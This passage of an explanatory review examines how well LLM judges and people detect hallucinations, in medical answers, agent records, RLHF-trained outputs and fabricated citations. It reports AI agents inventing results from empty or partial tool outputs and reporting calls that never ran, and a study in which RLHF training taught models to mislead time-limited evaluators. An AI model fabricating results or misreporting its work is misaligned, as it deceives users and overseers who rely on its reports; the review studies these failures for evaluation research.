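On accuracy, the panel agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. It agreed most with the ophthalmologist, perhaps partly because the ophthalmologist had prepared the reference answers. Bulla and colleagues selected the sample so that the panel had rated about half the answers inaccurate. This gives a clearer test of error detection than a sample with few errors, but kappa would probably be lower on ordinary answers.

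Completeness was harder for both clinicians and automated judges to assess. A false statement appears in the answer, but to find an omission they had to work out which medical questions the comment contained and check whether the answer had dealt with all of them.

The simple criterion for empathy helps explain the high agreement. An answer got the top score if it explicitly acknowledged the person's feelings or offered support, which is easy to see in the text. In an earlier study by Diekmann and colleagues, which Genovese and colleagues describe, five open models matched the experts' empathy labels only 49% of the time on average. They matched the labels for incorrect or inappropriate content 95% of the time, but serious problems were rare in the sample, so a judge that passed every answer might have scored nearly as well on that measure.

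None of the empathy results show whether a judge can detect hallucinations, because a kind answer can still be false. Style can also sway a judge's overall preference, as may have happened with the messages to prostate cancer patients. Pakull and colleagues had models and clinicians compare discharge summaries written by people with ones written by an AI model. The clinicians preferred the human summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge chosen for its close agreement with experts preferred it in 66.3%. Judges unrelated to the model that wrote the summaries also leaned towards AI text, so a general preference for AI prose is a better explanation than self-preference.

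*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on whether medical answers left out something important. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's reason was that it didn't warn about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

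The judges were also poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Their AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

An omission isn't a hallucination, because it states nothing false. But the same problem can affect hallucination checks that give one verdict per answer. If a doctor objects to an invented study and an LLM judge wrongly objects to a correct dose, both may mark the answer "inaccurate" and be counted as agreeing. Asking both to mark the words they object to would show the difference.

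### Rare errors and false alarms

In the most direct test of hallucination detection by Pakull and colleagues, judges looked for serious errors in letters that Llama 3.3 70B had written to explain cancer test results and treatment recommendations to patients. Two oncologists independently checked 710 sections, and a section counted as faulty if either marked a major or critical error.

This rule combines two incomplete lists, as in the asthma example, but without adjudication. It includes errors that one oncologist overlooked, but also any false alarms. Some of the errors that the judges "missed" may therefore have been flagged by one oncologist when the other would have rejected them.

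Recall of serious errors ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and prompt. MedGemma, the only model tested that had additional medical training, had the lowest recall. A version of Qwen3 with the extra rules had the highest, but still missed about 10% of the serious errors (95% interval 5% to 18%).

That version also had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the oncologists, an AC1 of 0.517, because it raised so many false alarms. The published figures suggest that about 90 sections contained serious errors. If so, the judge caught about 80 of them and wrongly flagged around 200 others. A hospital could use it to choose sections for review, but most of the flagged sections would contain no serious errors.

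A reasoning version of the same model, with the same rules, was more precise but found only 62% of the serious errors. Most judges had a high AC1 on this task, with a median of about 0.84. Most sections were sound, and as with VeriFact, overall agreement was high largely because the judges agreed about text with no errors.

### Local knowledge

LLM judges may do worse where good advice depends on local conditions. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used questions from Rwandan community health workers, answered by five AI models and by local clinicians. Six Rwandan doctors rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omissions and possible harm, and five LLM judges rated the same answers.

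Claude Opus 4.1, the best single judge, matched the doctors on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was mostly too harsh, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was mostly too lenient. A weighted combination of three judges matched the doctors on five criteria. A judge counted as matching the doctors if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs, so it could match them while scoring individual answers quite differently, as long as the differences cancelled out.

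Agreement on individual answers was low. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges. The doctors' agreement would probably have been lower if they hadn't first discussed scores that differed by more than one point.

Agreement among the automated judges doesn't mean their scores are right. Nearly all of them gave almost every answer a perfect score on the potential for demographic bias, such as bias based on gender or ethnicity, but the Rwandan doctors saw bias in some of the answers. If the doctors were right, nearly all the judges shared a blind spot.

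A lack of local knowledge is a plausible cause, but it fits the results only partly, because the judges didn't fail in the same way when they rated how well an answer reflected local conditions. Language seems to have mattered somewhat. Four of the five judges had average scores further from the doctors' for answers in Kinyarwanda than for answers in English, although Gemini's change was uncertain. The fifth, GPT-OSS, was closer to the doctors in Kinyarwanda. Only 108 of the answers were in Kinyarwanda.

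The judges had received the scoring criteria and four examples, but no Rwandan clinical guidelines. Williams and colleagues think guidelines or better examples might narrow the gap. They contrast their results with HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test set, where GPT-4.1 reportedly matched clinicians on all 34 criteria. Clinicians had already made much of the medical judgement for HealthBench by writing specific yes-or-no requirements for each conversation, such as the medicine and dose a good answer should mention. The model only had to check whether the answer met each one.

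## Fabrications in the records of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in steps, calling tools such as databases, sensors or search engines. Its record shows the model's reasoning at each step, the tool call and the result. A final answer can look reasonable even when nothing in the record supports it, so a judge looking for fabrications has to read the steps as well.

### How an early error reaches the answer

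Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, give an example from a simulated industrial site. A user asks whether the water flow in Chiller 6, a cooling machine, showed any anomalies during one week in 2020. The record has four steps:

1. An agent downloads the sensor data.
2. The same agent confirms that the data include the water flow.
3. A second agent runs an anomaly detector, which returns an empty result.
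4. A third agent answers that yes, there were anomalies that week.

Nothing about the answer itself looks wrong. The judge has to notice that step 3 produced nothing.

Incomplete results are harder to spot than empty ones. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs by four agents. Agents gave a fabricated answer in 38% of the runs with partial data, compared with 15% when the tool denied them access. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The $32,000 is consistent with the rows the agent received, so a judge can't detect the error by comparing the answer with the record. The judge needs the correct total or some sign that rows are missing.

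Agents sometimes report results from tools that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found agents that wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before making the call, so the agent reported a predicted result.

Gurram also tested the effect of an early mistake by changing a single detail in an agent's first tool call, such as London to Manchester. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs. The share that a panel of three LLM judges marked wrong rose by only 2.5 percentage points on the same runs. The panel had no correct values to check against, only descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and it marked about two thirds of the answers wrong even without the change.

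People who worked from the same descriptions also missed errors. Three annotators labelled 100 records and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa = 0.877). Gurram then compared their majority verdict with a program that replays the simulated tools. The two disagreed on 18 of the 85 records that the program could check. The replayed results supported the program in 16 of these, supported the annotators in none, and were ambiguous in two. In eight of the 18, the annotators had accepted a plausible result although no tool had run. The annotators probably shared this blind spot because none of them had the correct tool results.

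### An LLM judge on industrial workflows

Badave and colleagues collected 225 records from six model configurations working on 42 questions about industrial equipment. An LLM judge and a human reviewer, either a graduate student or a researcher, labelled each record. They could choose one or more of five types of hallucination:

- **Factual:** the agent states something that the data contradict.
- **Referential:** it refers to an object or earlier result that doesn't appear in the record.
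- **Logical:** its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.
- **Procedural:** it skips a required step, or claims to have completed one that it didn't.
- **Scope:** it acts outside its assigned role.

The chiller answer is both procedural and factual. Nearly half of the hallucinated records had more than one type.

These are the results for the 224 records with complete labels:

| | Reviewer: hallucination | Reviewer: none |
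|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 141 | 36 |
| Judge: none | 12 | 35 |

The judge had a recall of 92.2% and a precision of 79.7% against the reviewers' labels. These figures are less impressive given that the reviewers found hallucinations in 68% of the records, since flagging every record would have given a recall of 100% and a precision of 68%. The judge flagged half of the records that the reviewers considered clean, and its kappa with them was 0.456.

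Some of the judge's extra flags probably came from different rules. The reviewers didn't count a failed task as a hallucination unless the agent had clearly made something up, whereas the judge was told to count skipping necessary steps and stopping early. The judge also tended to flag simple repetition, and sometimes flagged agents that had honestly reported a tool failure.

The judge may also have had less information than the reviewers. Its prompt had fields for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and the final response, but no separate field for tool results. Unless the thinking field included them, the judge's input did not show that the anomaly detector had returned nothing.

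Badave and colleagues call the human review blind, but each reviewer's PDF contained the judge's verdict, with instructions to ignore it at first. Anchoring could therefore have raised the reviewers' agreement with the judge.

The low kappa is hard to interpret because only one person reviewed each record, so we don't know how well two reviewers would have agreed. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who labelled errors in agent records had a kappa of 0.472 with each other, while an LLM's average kappa with them was 0.538. Badave and colleagues' judge may have agreed with the reviewer about as well as a second person would have. Nobody adjudicated the disputes, so the judge's precision and recall only measure its agreement with the one person who reviewed each record.

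### Detecting an error and classifying it

The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 80 records. The judge missed hallucinations that the reviewers had found in 12 records and flagged 36 records that the reviewers had passed. In the other 32, both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or where it occurred.

The figure of 32 is probably too low. Of the 141 records that both flagged, the judge and the reviewer chose exactly the same types in only 82 and differed in the other 59. Reviewers recorded for themselves whether they agreed with the judge, and seem to have accepted many partial matches as agreement.

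Agreement varied widely by type:

| Type | Records marked by reviewer | Records marked by judge | Marked by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 49 | 42 | 33 | 0.656 |
| Procedural | 95 | 104 | 78 | 0.613 |
| Factual | 65 | 74 | 50 | 0.595 |
| Logical | 21 | 10 | 4 | 0.211 |
| Referential | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0.176 |

The judge found only three of the 17 referential hallucinations that reviewers had marked, although raw agreement on that type was 91%.

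Badave and colleagues suggest that logical and referential errors are harder because a reader has to compare several steps, while the other three types are visible within a single step. That makes sense for factual errors. But by the paper's definitions, procedural and scope errors need even more context, since the reader must know the required workflow and each agent's role.

Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The judge's prompt described referential errors as mentions of things that don't exist, so the judge could overlook a made-up earlier result about a real chiller. But the definitions of scope also differed, with the prompt describing it as answering a different question, and scope still had the highest kappa.

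Detection is easier than classification partly because two judges can agree that there is an error without having found the same one. The clinicians and LLM judges, for example, called medical answers incomplete for different reasons. To agree on the type of error, both judges have to notice the same error and describe it the same way. In the chiller record, one reader might object to the missing analysis and another to the invented anomaly, and both objections would be valid.

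The same gap appears between human annotators. In *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), graduate-level annotators labelled 693 agent records. Before discussion, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether there was a hallucination, 81.9% on its category and 77.9% on the step responsible. Detection was unusually easy here because annotators had the correct answer and only needed to compare it with the agent's. Kaynar and colleagues' two LLM judges had a kappa of 0.91 when they graded final answers against known answers, but only 0.58 when they classified the agents' behaviour.

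Annotators sometimes agree more on which step caused a failure than on what kind of mistake it was. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators per record to find the earliest mistake that caused a failure and to classify what it contradicted, such as the user's instructions or an earlier tool result. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for the step and 0.41 for the classification on customer-service tasks, and 0.67 and 0.38 on longer coding tasks. The figures for the step are probably somewhat inflated, because annotators could see three models' suggestions. The researchers also dropped 24 of the 110 coding records because no two annotators had chosen the same step.

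### Why two auditors of research agents agreed more

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (January 2026), Zhan, Fan and colleagues report much closer agreement. They built a program that splits a research agent's record into single actions and claims, then checks each one. Two specialists audited its output on 20 records with about 440 of these units each, or about 8,800 in total. Their kappa was 0.83.

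That figure isn't directly comparable with Badave and colleagues' 0.456, which measures agreement between an LLM and a person on whole records. Several features of the audit could also have raised the audit's figure.

The units were small, so a rater could decide whether one passage supported one claim without remembering the rest of the record. A verdict on a whole record combines many such decisions, and one wrong decision can change the verdict, just as SAFE failed a whole sentence in a research report if it rejected a single fact.

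The auditors also followed the same written procedure. After reading the record and its web pages, they made four checks in a fixed order:

1. Did the program copy the record correctly?
2. Did it split the text into units that make sense on their own?
3. Did it judge correctly whether each action fitted the user's request?
4. Where it traced an error to an earlier one, did the later error really depend on it?

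They entered their verdicts in a spreadsheet with one row per unit, which made it hard to skip anything.

Both auditors had a master's degree in computer science, specialised in language processing and had fact-checking experience. Similar training helps people apply a rule the same way, but it can also give them the same blind spots. Because both reviewed the program's output, its verdicts could also have biased them in the same direction. The study didn't vary any of these conditions, so it can't show which mattered most.

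It also doesn't show how accurate the auditors were. They spent 10 to 20 seconds on each unit, which is enough to compare a claim with a passage already on the screen but rarely enough to investigate a source. Experts checking finished research reports had far more time per sentence and still missed over a quarter of the planted errors.

After each round, the auditors settled their disagreements and the researchers used the results to improve the program. The share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% in the first round to 46% in the second and 4% in the third. The program would probably do worse on new records, since the researchers had used these 20 to improve it.

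### The cost of reading everything

One pass through the 20 records took 25 to 50 person-hours, or 1¼ to 2½ hours per record. If both auditors spent that long in each of the three rounds, the audit took 150 to 300 person-hours, not counting their discussions. That much work is manageable for testing a grader, but not for monitoring a busy system. Checking 1,000 similar records a day would take roughly 160 to 310 people working eight-hour days, even if only one person read each record.

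Other detailed audits have taken similar amounts of time. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) report that labelling and verifying an agent record took 110 to 120 minutes, even though annotators didn't check information outside the record. The first labelling took only 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of verification took the rest. Verification changed 5% to 6% of the steps in the records reviewed. Hallucinations that didn't involve a tool accounted for more than a fifth of those changes, so they were among the labels changed most often.

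Badave and colleagues' reviewers needed only 8 to 12 minutes per record. At that speed, 17 to 25 people could review 1,000 records in one working day. But the records were much shorter, and the reviewers didn't have to judge hundreds of separate claims.

Someone who read only the end of a record would save time but miss where many problems start. Of the errors that led to later ones in the research agents from Google and OpenAI, Zhan and colleagues' program placed more than 57% in the first third of the record.

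An LLM could instead point people to the step that needs checking, but this has worked poorly on long records. Qi and colleagues gave seven models records of failed runs and asked them to identify the step that caused the failure. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label on 52.5% of the customer-service records, which averaged 29 steps. On coding records, which averaged 120 steps, no model matched it on more than 17.4%. Unlike the models, the human annotators could see which tests or requirements the agent had failed. A company that records those details could give them to the model, but many everyday tasks have no such test.

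## Confident errors that human readers miss

People find fewer factual errors in an AI answer when it sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured this by changing the tone of AI answers and comparing crowd workers' error counts with their own.

### Changing the tone of an answer

Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer "how to" questions. Hidden instructions had the models sound authoritative and persuasive in some answers, and use a cautious tone, simple words or technical language in others. Crowd workers, told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, then marked the factual errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers carefully checked 300 of these themselves. The table leaves out refusals. The paper gives only percentages, but the counts in the last column reproduce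 them.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, by crowd workers | Answers with a factual error, by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% (12 of 59) |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% (14 of 57) |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% (15 of 60) |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% (11 of 59) |

Crowd workers reported errors about two thirds less often in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers reported them twice as often in assertive answers. The workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers in answers written without a hidden instruction, and less than a tenth as many in assertive answers.

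The experiment doesn't establish that assertive answers contain more errors. The researchers' counts are small, so the difference between 14 of 57 and 6 of 48 could be chance, and the cautious answers were shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the workers' low count for assertive answers would be justified only if those answers were much more accurate, and nothing in the researchers' labels suggests that. Technical language had little effect on the workers' counts, so a confident tone seems to matter more.

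The design probably accounts for part of the overall gap between the workers and the researchers. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four workers' verdicts, so an error that only one worker noticed was not counted. The workers also had little reason to investigate. They earned £0.60 for checking each pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and a typical hourly rate above £13 implies they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

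General impressions also affected how the workers judged facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different request. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, which doesn't follow from being off topic. When other workers gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. Assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality.

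### Three minutes to check an answer

Those overall scores matter because developers use similar ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that score well with a reward model, an automated grader that imitates human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after this training.

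For question answering, the researchers hired 35 freelancers experienced in reading tasks. Each freelancer saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the answer a model chose, with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the model's training. People with no time limit provided the correct answers to the reading questions, and a full set of tests determined whether a program worked.

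| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After | All verdicts that were wrong, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

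The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people accepted 18 to 24 percentage points more of their wrong answers. In the worst case, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. Readers used their full three minutes on the model's answers from both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators weren't putting in less effort. But the passages averaged nearly 4,000 words and take about 15 minutes to read, so these error rates are for experienced people who had too little time to check the source.

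Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was unrealistic. In the reading task, neither reward model was given the passage, so neither could determine which answer was correct. The model being trained was given a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check long texts either, but the original paper doesn't mention these limits.

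Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They tested only one of the three set-ups, changed several things at once, and did not repeat the human evaluation.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to catch, but it doesn't affect the human measurements. People accepted wrong answers at the rates in the table, including 30% to 47% of the wrong answers given before the training, regardless of what produced them. The experiment is good evidence that short reviews miss many errors, but much weaker evidence about how current models behave after training.

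Accepting a wrong answer in a test is also different from acting on it. A review article by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey, as described by the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), separates three consumer responses to hallucinations from AI advisers: skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it to make a decision). Someone can doubt a chatbot's advice and still follow it without checking. Hosking and Wen measured whether people asked to judge answers recognised the errors, so their figures don't show how often ordinary users rely on false advice.

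### Are automated graders swayed too?

The reading experiment gives some evidence that automated graders can score convincing text above correct text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. With the full passages and the newer model, scores and accuracy rose together. Missing information was probably only part of the cause, because the newer model's accuracy didn't fall with the shortened passages, although it stayed close to chance.

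This may not carry over to LLM judges. A reward model scores the whole answer, whereas the prompt for an LLM judge can include the source and an instruction to look for false statements. The experiment also didn't vary confidence separately from content. The clinical studies in which LLM judges tended to prefer AI-written patient messages and discharge summaries didn't either, since those texts differed from the human ones in many ways.

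Researchers could use the method of Hosking and colleagues to test directly whether tone affects a judge's recall. They would write each false claim in both a cautious and an assertive tone, then compare the judge's recall on the two versions. They could run the test with and without a verified reference answer.

### Fabricated references in published work

Readers can miss an invented reference even when there is no persuasive writing around it. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and published a list of 100 hallucinated references from 53 papers. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, and the conference had told them to flag hallucinations.

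Some of the references look normal. One credits the economist Claudia Goldin with a 2014 article on occupational choices and the gender wage gap. The journal is real, but the volume and page numbers belong to an unrelated article, and Goldin never published one with that title. Others should have been obvious, such as a reference whose author is "Firstname Lastname and Others". Probably nobody read that line, since a reviewer who did is unlikely to have found it convincing.

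GPTZero sells the tool that flagged these references, and its own staff confirmed the results, so outside confirmation matters. *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a statement from the NeurIPS board that neither confirms nor disputes individual cases. The board pointed out that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since the authors may only have asked an LLM to format an incomplete citation. One listed paper's authors did acknowledge a mistake and supplied the intended reference, which has a different title. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the same 100 references using GPTZero's data, so it adds no independent confirmation that they are fake.

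Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they measured how often searches failed before LLMs came into wide use and counted only the increase. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law.

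The arXiv papers in their data average about 30 references, so 0.39% is roughly 12 hallucinated references per 100 papers. GPTZero reported about two per 100 NeurIPS papers. The papers and definitions differ, but the comparison does not suggest that GPTZero's total was inflated. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) also reports about 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences, and ACL, the main conference in that field, issued a statement about rejecting such papers outright.

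Zhao and colleagues also estimated that about 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderation, which doesn't aim to check reference lists. For biology preprints that later appeared in journals, they estimated that editors, reviewers and authors had left 85% of the hallucinated references in place.

The same thing happens in consulting reports. In June 2026, GPTZero examined a KPMG report on AI agents that had been public since October 2025. According to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, GPTZero found that only five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources and that the other 40 had fake titles. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) more cautiously describes those 40 as having flawed details, and notes that nobody has confirmed how much KPMG used AI.

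The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* reports that KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its claims about how they used AI. Staff at those organisations could recognise false claims about their own work that a search for the cited titles might have missed.

An expert reader can also notice invented references. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, alerted the media to fabricated references in a $290,000 Deloitte report for the Australian government. Deloitte confirmed that some references were incorrect and agreed to a partial refund. Rudge knew the field, unlike most readers of a long government report, and the report was already public when he alerted the media.

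### Why looking up the title works

A reader can see whether a reference has plausible authors, a sensible title and a well-known journal, but these are weak evidence that the work exists, because an LLM can easily produce all of them. A reader who searches for the exact title can check whether the work turns up, without having to judge whether the title sounds right.

A person could do the same search, but checking every reference is tedious. Suppose one of a paper's 30 references is invented and a reviewer looks up five at random. The reviewer has only a one in six chance of finding the invented one. A program can look up all 30, so its main advantage is thoroughness rather than better judgement.

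This advantage applies only to questions a database can answer. Someone still has to check whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it, and raters in the TREC track sometimes did this carelessly.

### False alarms and missed fakes

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fake. In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers about LLMs reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be found. Its author withdrew the figure that November. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, traced the 939 citations behind it and found that none was fabricated. The program had read the papers as PDFs, and missing spaces joined identifiers to the words that followed. At least 652 of the citations were to real works, and another 208 seem to have been pieces of tables and captions that the program wrongly extracted as references. When İlter repeated the audit with the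 authors' original files, 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

Gaps in databases are another common cause of false alarms. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) searched for known papers in DBLP, a computer science database. DBLP contained 87.4% of the papers on AI but only 8.8% of those on quantum computing, which mostly appear in physics journals. Anyone who treated a missing entry as proof of fabrication would have wrongly flagged 228 of the 250 quantum computing papers. Blog posts, theses and technical reports can also be wrongly flagged because many databases leave them out.

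Lookup also misses some fakes, often because they combine details of real works. İlter's first automated pass over the original files flagged 49 references as suspect, but only five were fabricated, a precision of 10%. The program classed the other eight fabricated references as partial matches because their titles were close to real ones. Recall was therefore 38% (5 of 13), and could be lower because nobody rechecked the 8,645 references that the program had verified.

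Those 8,645 could well include some fakes by a broader definition. The program accepted any reference whose title matched a real work, without comparing authors. GPTZero's list includes real titles with invented authors, which would have passed this check. Comparing authors would catch them, but it would help less when the title has changed too, because the search may not find the real work.

Databases can appear to confirm a fake reference. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a nonexistent paper that Google Scholar listed. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that other authors copied could count as real, which would make their estimate too low.

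GPTZero says that its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It acknowledges that its false positive rate is higher but gives no figure. It recommends that a person review every flag, and the result depends partly on how carefully that person works. İlter prepared the final verdicts with help from an AI assistant, and no second person checked them independently. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, researchers searched by hand for each of 464 suspicious references. A second reviewer then searched again for those without a credible record. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if these searches failed and they could show that some of its details were invented.

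## Using a small human sample to test and correct a grader

A few hundred human labels can show whether an automated grader is good enough to replace a rater, and can correct the hallucination rate it reports. Both uses assume that the human labels are right.

### The alternative annotator test

Kappa measures how closely a grader agrees with people, but nothing in the formula determines how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a standard: the grader should agree with a group of raters about as well as a member of the group does. At least three raters label the same items, and the test then runs as follows:

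1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, compare how many of the remaining raters the grader matches with how many the left-out rater matches. Whoever matches more wins the item, and a tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items that each of them won or tied.
4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
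5. The grader beats this rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's reduced share.
6. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three raters label 100 answers, and we leave out rater A. The grader and A tie on 80 answers, A wins 12 and the grader wins 8. A's share of wins and ties is therefore 92%, and the grader's is 88%. The allowance for experts subtracts 20 points from A's share, leaving 72%, so the grader clearly beats A. The allowance for crowd workers subtracts only 10 points, leaving 82%, and the grader's six-point lead could be chance. Whether a grader passes on the same labels can therefore depend on how much the researcher thinks an expert's time is worth.

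A good grader could usually pass with 50 to 100 items when the allowance was 0.2, but typically needed 100 to 150 when it was 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues came closest to testing hallucination detection when they used SummEval's ratings for consistency with the article. Five of the six models, including GPT-4o, beat none of the three experts. The sixth, a small Mistral model, beat all three, although its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.10, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 for the other models. The experts had given 89% of the summaries the top score. Mistral gave it to 97%, so it tied with them on most items, while GPT-4o gave it to only 34%.

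When hallucinations are rare, a grader that never flags anything can pass the test. Suppose three experts all flag the same 10 answers out of 100. A grader that flags nothing ties with each expert on the other 90, so its share of 90% exceeds the expert's reduced share of 80%. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the items so that flagged and unflagged answers count equally overall. The grader's share then drops to 50%, and it fails.

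*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, avoids this problem by taking three human labels per item, replacing one with the LLM's label, and measuring how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The LLM passes if the swap is very unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so in the example above, the grader that passes everything would lower it from 1 to about 0.47 and fail. Different items can also have different raters, which helps when documents are so long that each person can check only a few.

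Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 sets of human labels, most of them unrelated to hallucinations. With a standard prompt, the LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%), and about 100 items were often enough for the test. One set of images also had independent correct labels. On that set, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But Omar and colleagues point out that the test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with the raters.

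### Correcting the rate with sensitivity and specificity

A grader that passes such a test can still report the wrong hallucination rate, because its false alarms and missed errors rarely cancel out exactly. If we know its sensitivity (its recall on hallucinated answers) and its specificity (the share of sound answers it passes), we can work back to the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

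Suppose a grader flags 20% of answers and correctly classifies 90% of hallucinated answers and 90% of sound ones. The true hallucination rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 12.5%. Out of 10,000 answers, 1,250 are hallucinated, and the grader catches 1,125 of them. It also flags 875 of the 8,750 sound answers, for a total of 2,000 flags.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version that is easier to remember: the flag rate minus the false alarm rate, divided by recall minus the false alarm rate. Here that is 10% divided by 80%.

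Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Researchers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels, so Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. They tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration, the correction reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

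When the true rate is low, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments. On the 164 pairs with known labels used for calibration, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false alarm rate of about 1% to 9%. If a hallucination grader with this record flagged 10% of answers, the corrected rate would be about 8%, but uncertainty about the false alarm rate alone means it could be as low as 1% or as high as 11%.

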